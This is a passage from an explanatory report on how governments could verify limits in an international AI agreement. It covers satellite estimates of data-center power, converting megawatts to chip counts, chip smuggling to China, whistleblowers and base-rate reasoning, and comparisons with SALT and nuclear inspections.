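Most results are less precise. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the owner runs the equipment. Where the researchers had another estimate to compare with, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But they had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it might do worse at an unfamiliar site. Overall, they estimate that 80 percent of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, this means roughly 71 to 140 MW, and one site in five would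 be outside that range.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines satellite and drone images with a financial filing in which the owner reported a first group of about 110,000 processors using 210 MW. Epoch AI converted this to 239 MW of IT power, which fitted the cooling equipment it could see.

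Epoch AI's estimates made it possible to check a claim by Musk. In a January 17, 2026 post, quoted in a legal notice from Earthjustice, he called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI put its IT power at 239 MW in January and 490 MW in April. The usual error and the difference between IT power and total facility power can't explain the January gap, since even raising 239 MW by 40 percent for one and then another 40 percent for the other gives only about 470 MW. Musk may have been counting something else, such as planned capacity.

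The turbines in Southaven provide another rough check. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* gives the combined capacity of all 27 turbines as nearly 500 MW. If each had the same capacity, the 15 that Floodlight saw running could have supplied up to about 280 MW. The turbines alone could not have supplied a gigawatt, though the site may also have had power from the grid.

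Rankings of the largest sites go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, put an Amazon data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. A newer Epoch AI ranking returns Colossus 2 to first place with 1,246 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An AI commission would therefore need new figures at almost every session, whereas the Americans in SALT could make one record of unfinished Soviet silos and use it for years.

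### What the public database misses

The newer ranking covers 99 data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. In December 2026, Epoch AI compared the computing capacity of the sites in its database with estimates of chip sales, and calculated that the database covered 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find.

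Most of the sites it covers are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits and companies file detailed reports for investors. The researchers accept smaller sites elsewhere to balance the coverage, but they often have less information about them. Graybeal noticed a similar imbalance in the 1970s. A Chinese analyst today can combine satellite images of an American data center with its permits, while an American studying a Chinese site must rely more on the images.

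China does publish some useful information. For Horinger, the researchers used a local government's announcement that one building had passed its completion checks, and a reported figure for how full the district's data centers were. They estimate that by August 2026 the site had 170 MW of IT power, nearly twice as much as in May. At the northern end of the campus, they saw none of the cooling capacity they associate with AI. Images can therefore suggest whether a data center is for AI or ordinary computing, though an owner could install extra cooling early or keep it indoors.

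Images show less about who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes another site in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW of IT power, where the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This uncertainty would matter for an agreement that limited each developer instead of each site.

Most of the test cases also involved owners with no reason to disguise their fans. A government could hide capacity by building a roof over its cooling equipment or running cooling pipes to a neighboring factory, or exaggerate it by installing equipment it didn't need. The error figures don't account for either kind of deception.

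### From megawatts to chips

When the type of chip is known, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment in the servers and the building. It then multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip and divides by the speed of an H100 to get H100-equivalents. When researchers don't know the type, they infer it from what the owner probably had available at the time.

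Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agreement allowed no more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, and that the cooling equipment at a site implied 120 MW of IT power. With an error of a factor of 1.4, the true figure would probably be between 86 and 168 MW. The number of chips depends on how much power each H100-equivalent needs, and real sites provide three values:

- Data from Epoch's directory, copied by Globaia, give 17.3 MW for 11,470 H100-equivalents at a small xAI site in Atlanta that mostly uses H100s, or about 1.5 kilowatts (kW) each.
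- The first group of processors at Colossus 2, which were newer Nvidia GB200s, used 239 MW for 278,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.86 kW each.
- Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, has 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kW each.

| Chips in the 120 MW building | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range for an error of a factor of 1.4 | Within a limit of 100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
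| Nvidia H100 | 80,000 | 57,000 to 111,000 | Probably, but not certain |
| Nvidia GB200 | 140,000 | 100,000 to 195,000 | Probably not |
| Huawei Ascend | 57,000 | 41,000 to 80,000 | Very probably |

The same photograph could therefore support three different conclusions. An observer who didn't know which chips were inside could not rule out anything from 41,000 to 195,000 H100-equivalents, nearly a fivefold range. Better images of the fans would narrow the range in each row of the table but would not show which row applies. The owner could also exceed the limit by replacing old chips with new ones, without changing anything outside.

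The answer would change again if the limit counted physical chips. At Colossus 2's power use per processor, 120 MW would run about 55,000 GB200s. That is well under 100,000, even though they would have as much computing power as 140,000 H100s.

Real estimates of computing capacity at a given power vary this much too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists two 118 MW sites. Meta's data center in Los Lunas, New Mexico, which has new Nvidia chips, has an estimated 134,000 H100-equivalents, while Envision Galaxy in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 48,000. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI also changed its assumptions about which chips Huawei was using at its site in Wuhu. Its estimate of the site's computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. A government that had raised a compliance question based on the earlier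 capacity estimate might have had to withdraw the question, even though nothing at the site had changed.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that in late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about a data center's power use or the number and type of its chips. Analysts can now estimate the power capacity of many large sites to within about 40 percent, which partly answers the doubts about power, but the doubts about chips still seem right.

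A Bloomberg investigation published in July 2025 found 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai that expected to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, which the United States did not allow companies to export to China, according to a summary in The Decoder. About 70 percent of the planned capacity was for one complex near the desert city of Yiwu, where construction was under way. But Bloomberg found no evidence that China had gathered that many banned chips or could do so, according to passages quoted on the link blog skybrian. Images of the finished buildings could show how much power the owners had prepared for, but not whether the racks held banned Nvidia chips, Huawei chips or no chips.

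### Training or inference

An agreement might restrict training large models while leaving companies free to run finished ones. The two activities look the same from above because they use the same buildings and often the same chips. Outsiders have mostly learned what particular sites are used for from what people have said. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the plan, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use them only for inference. The operator of the Bayin Ulanqab site has said that the site handles training. DeepSeek could later use its installed chips for training without changing anything a satellite could see.

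In principle, power use could help an observer distinguish training from inference. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together within seconds. Power use during inference depends more on when customers send requests, so it might follow a daily pattern. These are only tendencies, and a company can flatten the daily pattern by filling quiet hours with other work.

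*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers whether inspectors could classify what chips are doing from outward measures such as power consumption. It calls this "likely difficult" if a well-resourced government is trying to mislead the inspectors, but says it might be feasible, especially if they have temporary access to the code. They could then record the power use of known training and inference tasks and use those records as examples. But this approach requires the other side to have already agreed to let them in.

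Telling training from inference by changes in power use would be harder still from outside the site. A satellite that passes over even once an hour can't record changes that last seconds, and concrete and cooling water warm up too slowly for a thermal image to show them. A meter on the power line could record them, but only for the site as a whole. Epoch AI points out that a data center may run many jobs at once or divide its space among several users, whose power use would be mixed together. Batteries, like those at Colossus 2, could also smooth out the changes before they reached the grid. No one has publicly shown that they can reliably tell training from inference this way at a foreign data center.

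Knowing a site's capacity isn't enough either, because a large site can complete a significant training run within days. At full speed, the chips at Horinger could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. If Huawei could connect them all and keep them working at a third of that speed, they would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over two days. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the Horinger chips could perform at that rate in a little over eight days. An observer could see that Huawei had enough capacity for such a run, and even that the fans were turning at the time, but couldn't tell from this whether the run had taken place.

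## Could chip flows and other intelligence reveal an undeclared AI project?

A government that wants to train a large model in secret may hide its chips well once it has them, but first someone must make, sell and ship them, and each step can leave records. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. They also expect advances in distributed training, in which computers at different sites work on the same model, to let many data centers act as one. An observer might then find several small sites without realizing that they were training the same model.

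Chips are also easier to track than data or algorithms. As the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, large-scale AI development fills whole data centers with equipment, which makes the equipment easier to monitor. Researchers can copy an algorithm, unlike a chip, onto a memory stick.

### From the factory to the data center

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies those chips with data quickly. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the logic chips to the memory.

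Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that this concentration would let governments track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of AI chip.) If tracking failed, governments could halt production, because only a handful of plants would be involved. They think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible today and probably will be for some years. But they examined only technical feasibility, not commercial and legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's controls.

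Chips become harder to count after they leave the factory. A manufacturer builds them into servers and sells the servers to a cloud company or a distributor, which may ship them through several countries before anyone switches them on. Customs records may show that a crate crossed a border, but not whether the buyer later resold its contents.

The two governments would also start with different information. American officials can demand sales records from Nvidia and might get them from companies in allied countries, while Chinese officials would depend more on published figures and espionage. The advantage is reversed for chips made in China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of Huawei's Ascend chips, which can reach a Chinese data center without passing through foreign customs. An American estimate of their number would have to rest on intelligence about the factory, the machines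 it has bought and its supply of memory.

Even the American government does not automatically know where American chips end up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a research group in Washington, recommends that the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), track sales of these chips.

### The chip balance

An intelligence agency could use production and trade figures to check another country's declaration, much as an accountant checks a warehouse:

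Chips unaccounted for = made + imported − declared − exported − retired

Suppose the agency adds up the chips a country has made and imported, subtracts those exported and retired, and gets 1,000,000. It believes this estimate is accurate to within 10 percent, or 100,000 chips either way. The country declares 950,000, which is 50,000 fewer than the estimate. If the country does have all the chips it declares, it could be hiding anywhere from zero to 150,000 more. An official who treated the 50,000 gap as proof of cheating could easily accuse an honest government.

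Yet 50,000 chips could matter a great deal. If each were as powerful as an H100, and the owner used them as efficiently as in the earlier calculation for Huawei's Horinger site, they could perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three and a half days. To detect a gap of that size, the agency would need a count with an error well under 5 percent, and the error would have to shrink as the industry grew. With 10 million chips in the country, it would have to be well under half a percent.

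Serial numbers would help more than better estimates. If the factory recorded every chip's serial number and each owner reported which chips it held, officials could look for particular missing chips instead of arguing about totals. Retired chips would need their own rules, since an owner could report a working chip as broken and move it elsewhere. For a similar reason, SALT's negotiators specified how to dismantle a launcher.

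A register that began with an agreement would not cover the chips already in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden capacity only at the start. But that search would be large. They cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

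The two researchers think that someone could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is not very reassuring, because xAI, one of the leading American developers, had computing power equal to roughly 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is.

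Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, provides an example of a chip balance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites had found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports, so an ordinary counting error is unlikely to explain it. But the chips might have been in storage, on their way to another site or in China. Epoch AI's estimate of how many had reached China included the possibility that none had.

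### How well do governments track chips now?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smuggling around these controls is the best available test of how well a government can track chips, because American officials have had the legal power and a strong reason to investigate it.

Estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median estimate would have made up about 10 percent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, though the share could have been anywhere from 1 to 40 percent. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS figure into 2025. Epoch AI then made its own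 estimate and compared it with the other two.

| Estimate of smuggled computing power | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, 2024 and 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, so their overlap is weaker confirmation than it appears. Zakaria used the CNAS estimate as his starting point, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

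Epoch AI estimated how many chips had been smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up public allegations that companies had diverted chips bound for lawful buyers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated the number of sellers in the Chinese market and how much each sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the second gave about 700,000.

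The largest uncertainty in the diversion method is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60. The rate is an estimate guided partly by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, not a measurement. Before any correction for false allegations, 300,000 known H100-equivalents would imply a total of 375,000 if the detection rate is 80 percent and 3 million if it is 10 percent.

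These numbers would make a chip balance for China very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in the alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China had obtained from legal imports and its own factories, which implies a lawful stock of around 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total between roughly 1.5 and 2.8 million. If Beijing had declared 1.5 million at the end of 2025, the undeclared stock could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 1.3 million.

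A real gap might also have an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI notes that China doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the United States has banned from export. A Chinese company might still leave them out of a declaration to protect its suppliers from American prosecutors, even if it was using them for work that the agreement allowed. The declaration would then be false even though the company had no secret AI project.

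### What the prosecutions revealed

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server manufacturer. Prosecutors charged several of its employees with diverting servers containing $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this involved about 80,000 chips, equivalent to roughly 141,000 H100s. But the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of the servers to China, all sent in April and May 2025. A plea agreement in a much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, covered 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. Courts have not yet tested most of the other allegations.

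In the Supermicro case, one commercial clue was that the buyer, according to the indictment, was ordering more servers than it had room to store or use. An investigator could notice that without knowing where the servers had gone. Export officials also stopped shipments to the buyer long before the public learned of the allegations, so press reports and indictments probably understate how early a government may become suspicious.

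The cases also show the limits of occasional checks by a manufacturer. A broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, which was large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless lists the 2,400 chips as diverted.

Much of the other evidence comes from sellers who had to advertise to find customers. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors offering banned chips online, and the New York Times soon found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell them. A secret government project would not have to advertise. CNAS (2023) thought that independent traders did most of the smuggling at that time, but expected more organized networks as AI became more important to the Chinese state. It noted that Iran and North Korea had built their nuclear programs with smuggled goods that also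 had civilian uses. Success in catching traders may therefore be a poor guide to how often investigators would catch an intelligence service.

Governments could make diversion harder by having chips report their own location. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which a chip answers messages from servers in known places, and the servers measure the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A late reply proves much less, since a slow network could also cause it. With several servers, an observer could narrow down the area without learning which building the chip was in.

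Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device and make the chip appear to be where it should be. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem and think current chips probably need better protection against tampering. A chip that stopped replying would also need explaining, but it might only have broken down or been switched off.

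### Insiders, money and messages

An undeclared project also needs engineers, construction workers, suppliers and officials. Any of them could disclose it, and the payments they receive or their absence from their usual jobs could attract attention.

Researchers have proposed using all of these sources, but some much more often than others. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six included satellites and five included protection for whistleblowers. Financial intelligence, monitoring of researchers' employment, and interception of communications or hacking each appeared in only two.

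Bank records might show that a company with no obvious business was paying for servers and electrical transformers. Employment records might show that specialists in large-scale AI training had left well-known companies for an obscure institute. Either pattern could help an agency decide where to look. But a government can pay its own suppliers through its own banks, and AI researchers may leave for secret military work that an agreement does not restrict.

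In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate sources of evidence. They think whistleblower programs could start with relatively little preparation because they need no new technology. Intelligence agencies may not need the other government's permission to gather evidence, but an outside party would find their evidence harder to check. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three sources unclear. For whistleblowing, it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

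A project that needs fewer people is safer from whistleblowers as well as from satellites. If each person who knows about a project has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of 500 people reports it that year is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92 percent. With 50 people, it is only about 22 percent. These probabilities are invented, and the assumption of independence is generous, since a government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them all.

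A well-placed insider can reveal things that photographs can't show, such as what the chips are training and who ordered it. But the insider may be mistaken, or may invent a story in return for money or asylum. If the agency has little other evidence, it will have trouble telling whether the account is true.

AI itself may change the value of these sources. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and widely available while filling the world with false information and noise. AI may also make electronic communications less secure. The article concludes that human agents will therefore become more important. But AI could also make those agents harder to reach, since counterintelligence services might use it, the article warns, to predict where foreign officers will meet them.

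Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centers, where someone could plant a spying device or alter equipment without hacking anything. They are concerned about the theft of American data, but the same physical access could let either government watch the other's companies. It would be of little use for finding a secret project, because the project's owner would be unlikely to share a building with foreign companies.

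### Why one clue is weak

Most suspicious-looking buildings probably contain no violation, which makes even a good test misleading. Suppose 1 suspect building in 200 contains a violation, and a test detects 90 percent of violations but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the buildings without one. The following table applies the test to 20,000 suspect buildings.

| Buildings remaining | Violations | Innocent buildings | Share that are violations |
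|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100 | 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by one clue | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Flagged by two independent clues | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
| Flagged by three independent clues | about 73 | 2 or 3 | 97% |

The flagged building has about a 92 percent chance of being innocent, because the 5 percent of innocent buildings that the test wrongly flags greatly outnumber the real violations. An official who hears that the test is "90 percent accurate" might wrongly think the building is probably a violation. Still, the flag makes a violation more than sixteen times as likely as before, which may justify a closer look.

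A second clue of equal strength raises the probability to about 62 percent, but only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Cryptocurrency mines show how they might not be. They run computers around the clock, so they draw power steadily and give off a lot of heat, as AI data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 such mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. An analyst studying power records and a colleague looking at cooling equipment could easily both mistake a mine for an AI data center. If half of the buildings wrongly flagged by the first clue were also wrongly flagged by the second, two positive results would mean a probability of only about 14 percent.

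Evidence of a different kind would be more useful. A mine could explain heat and power use, but not a shipping record for 20,000 AI chips or a job advertisement for people to train language models. The sources also need to be independent. Two agencies that report the same defector's story provide only one piece of evidence, as do two newspapers that rely on the same leaked document. The American analysts who suspected lasers in 1975 had several readings, but all came from a satellite that was detecting burning gas.

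Requiring more clues also means missing more violations. If two independent tests each catch 90 percent of violations, requiring both to be positive will miss 19 percent. A government that required three such tests to be positive would almost never wrongly suspect a building, but it would miss more than a quarter of violations.

The calculation also depends on the number of candidate data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. If one data center among 1,000 were a violation, a data center that tested positive on the same test would have about a 1.8 percent chance of being the violation. If it were one among 20,000, the chance would be about 0.09 percent, and even two independent clues would raise it only to 1.6 percent.

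### Small and dispersed sites

A limit on small facilities would be much harder to check than a limit on large ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 MW, and its cooling equipment looks unusual on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size.

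The evidence for this boundary is limited and comes largely from a single program that recognized data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four sites are too few to establish where detection begins to fail. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public researchers.

If the owner actively conceals the site, Koopmanschap and Barten no longer rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. Splitting a project among several sites makes each one less conspicuous but requires more deliveries, staff and communication between sites, so intercepted messages and insiders might reveal what satellites missed. A complete register would still include the chips, wherever the owner put them.

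Better algorithms will make the problem worse by reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. A gap in the chip balance that seemed harmless when an agreement began might be large enough for a dangerous project five years later.

### How likely is discovery, and how soon?

No one has measured how often governments detect covert AI projects, and published estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. The most specific estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI. Its *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The group also tried to calculate how much computing power China could secretly set aside.

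The group's estimate, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation, with 80 percent confidence. The estimate assumes that China begins competently diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States competently carries out the group's recommended policies.

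The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than double Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. It can be as little as 1.4 percent of the world's total only if that total has passed 100 million. One author pointed out that the figure describes the project before any allowance for detection, so it doesn't measure whether the United States would find the chips later. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects, remain very uncertain, and could improve the analysis considerably with more work.

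Other studies are less specific about discovery. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on research, including some for finding covert projects, but ranks them by informal judgment of costs and benefits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could probably verify rules for AI in data centers within a few years. One of its schemes depends on installing special hardware in the data centers, so it would not help with an undeclared data center.

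The record for nuclear weapons is longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, originally focused on facilities that governments declared. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), this system repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s. The weapons programs connected with those facilities were all discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon. By contrast, the study found that verification of the INF Treaty, START and New START had no known major failures, and that the parties detected the few known attempts at serious violations.

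The word "known" matters because an undiscovered violation would leave the record looking perfect. This is less of a problem for old weapons programs, which would probably have come to light by now, than for recent ones.

National intelligence sometimes found what inspectors had missed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a case of intelligence agencies alerting the IAEA first. It also quotes an older judgment that such agencies would probably detect the construction of any significant undeclared facility, and that the state that found it could then inform the IAEA's governing board. The record supports some confidence in the agencies but doesn't establish a specific probability of detection.

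*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the chance that a state will secretly develop nuclear weapons. It assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5 percent chance of starting such a program in any year, and reports that the resulting rate fits IAEA assessments of about 90 percent detection. It would be a mistake to apply that 90 percent to AI, because nuclear inspectors look for materials with few ordinary uses, while a secret AI project could use the same chips as a bank or a video service.

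There is also much less time to discover an undeclared AI project than a nuclear program. A nuclear program may need years to produce its first weapon, so discovery after two years can still be early enough to stop it. In the Supermicro case, some of the servers reached China in the spring of 2025, and the charges were public by April 2026. In a year, 50,000 H100-equivalents could complete about a hundred training runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations each.

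## Which AI limits could each side check for itself?

SALT's negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could count them. An AI agreement could also start with what is visible, such as cooling towers. But governments worry about what a model can do, how its developers are building it and what people do with it, and very little of that can be seen from outside a building.

The table below sorts six possible limits by what a state could establish with its own intelligence, including satellites, trade records and informants. "Confirming" a breach here means establishing the facts with confidence. Officials would still have to judge whether those facts amounted to a breach of the agreement.

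| Possible limit | Best outside evidence | What the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center capacity | Cooling equipment, substations, heat | Confirm a large breach; question a small one |
| Chip stocks | Production, trade and sales records | A question; confirmation only with a lucky find |
| Size of a training run | The site's capacity and signs that it is running | A question at most |
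| Model capabilities | Tests of released models | Confirm some breaches by released models; usually nothing about secret ones |
| Research methods | Publications, hiring, informants | Usually nothing |
| Uses of a model | Effects elsewhere, such as a cyberattack | Usually nothing; sometimes a question |

A limit on data-center capacity would most resemble the SALT limits. If an agreement allowed no more than 100 MW at one site, an estimate of 300 MW would exceed the limit by far more than the usual error of about 40 percent. An estimate of 120 MW would be within that error and would justify only a question to the other side. For chip stocks, a government might intercept a shipment or recruit a well-placed informant, but its estimate of the total would rarely prove whether a limit had been broken.

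Outside evidence can show that a site had enough chips for a training run and was busy, or that it was too small for the run, which might end a suspicion. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. This would give each side warning without stopping development. A government could then ask about a busy data center whose owner had declared nothing, though the owner might truthfully answer that the data center was serving customers. If the government learned of an undeclared run only after the developer had finished and copied the model, the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

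Model capabilities are even less visible. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Other governments could read about this because the company chose to publish it. They could not have learned about the flaws from an image of the data center.

The uses of AI are similarly hidden. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. Because the attackers used Anthropic's product, the company presumably had records that no foreign observer had. A group that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would leave no such records with the developer.

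Both examples come from Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They acknowledge that an AI model largely wrote that part of their article, though both accounts describe Anthropic's own announcements. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and, hours later, a fraudulent email, with no change in the owner's equipment that an inspector could find.

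A ban on a research method would probably be the hardest to check. A developer could adopt a forbidden training technique by changing its code, without changing its staff, chips or building. If it suddenly stopped publishing, that might attract attention, but companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets.

### A missile silo and a data center

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines why governments manage to limit some military technologies and not others. It compares 24 technologies by two features. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

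If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, a government needs better intelligence or inspections to detect cheating. Inspectors are also likely to see secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail where both problems occur, which they call a "dead zone".

Long-range missiles were once hard to tell from civilian rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space program and military used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States therefore proposed a freeze, rejected by the Soviets in 1964, that called for inspections of space-launch sites as well as missile sites. By the early 1970s the two kinds had diverged. Space rockets had grown larger and still stood at well-known sites with extensive support buildings, while the missiles were in hardened silos.

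Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change had little to do with improvements in satellites, while Graybeal credited much of SALT to better monitoring. Both could be right about what made an agreement possible, since a visible difference helps only if the other side's monitoring is good enough to detect it.

The purpose of a data center is harder to determine than that of a silo. A silo holds a missile or, as the Americans discovered in the 1970s, occasionally a launch-control post. A data center can be used to train a model, answer customers' questions and design weapons in the same week, and its owner can change the work by loading different software. Rebuilding a silo for a larger missile usually required construction that a satellite could photograph.

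Intelligence can often locate a large data center but usually cannot determine what goes on inside without inspection. An American official wrote in 1967 that the same was true of nuclear facilities.

The number of sites is less of a problem, at least for large data centers. SALT II would have allowed each side 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, more than the highest estimate of the number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Intelligence agencies could reasonably keep a file on each of those data centers, but doing the same for the many thousands of smaller ones would take enormous effort.

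Senators were already worried about how fast the Soviets could build in 1979, when Senator Percy asked why they were developing a missile-defense radar that they could deploy rapidly. Howard Stoertz of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the existing system around Moscow had taken roughly seven to nine years to complete. He said the Soviets were now working on one whose launch sites might each take about six months to build instead of four or five years. He thought they wanted to be ready in case either country abandoned the ABM Treaty.

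AI companies build at roughly the faster pace. A site growing as quickly as xAI's Colossus 2 did in early 2026 could double in size between two sessions of a commission.

Missile silos and data centers differ most in their civilian use. An active silo has none, so limiting silos cost the Soviet and American economies almost nothing. A limit on data centers would also restrict banks, hospitals and video services.

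For such reasons, Vaynman and Volpe think efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. Their evidence doesn't test this directly, because their data set covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but leaves out components such as microprocessors. They note that including the excluded technologies would have made their theory look stronger, since most are hard to distinguish and widely used, and no international agreement limits them. But they concede that governments had little to gain from limiting those technologies.

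Daley is somewhat less pessimistic and places large AI computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be checked from outside. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and there may be no sign outside the factory of which one it is making. A large training cluster may have just as many uses, but it takes up a building and consumes a lot of electricity.

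These views conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different limits. To check a rule against military AI, observers would have to tell military from civilian computing, which they can't do from outside. A ceiling on all large data centers would be easier to check because observers would not need to know what the computing was for, just as SALT II's counting rules did not require anyone to look inside a silo. But a ceiling that ignored purpose would also restrict a great deal of harmless work, which governments might well find unacceptable.

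### When a limit loses its meaning

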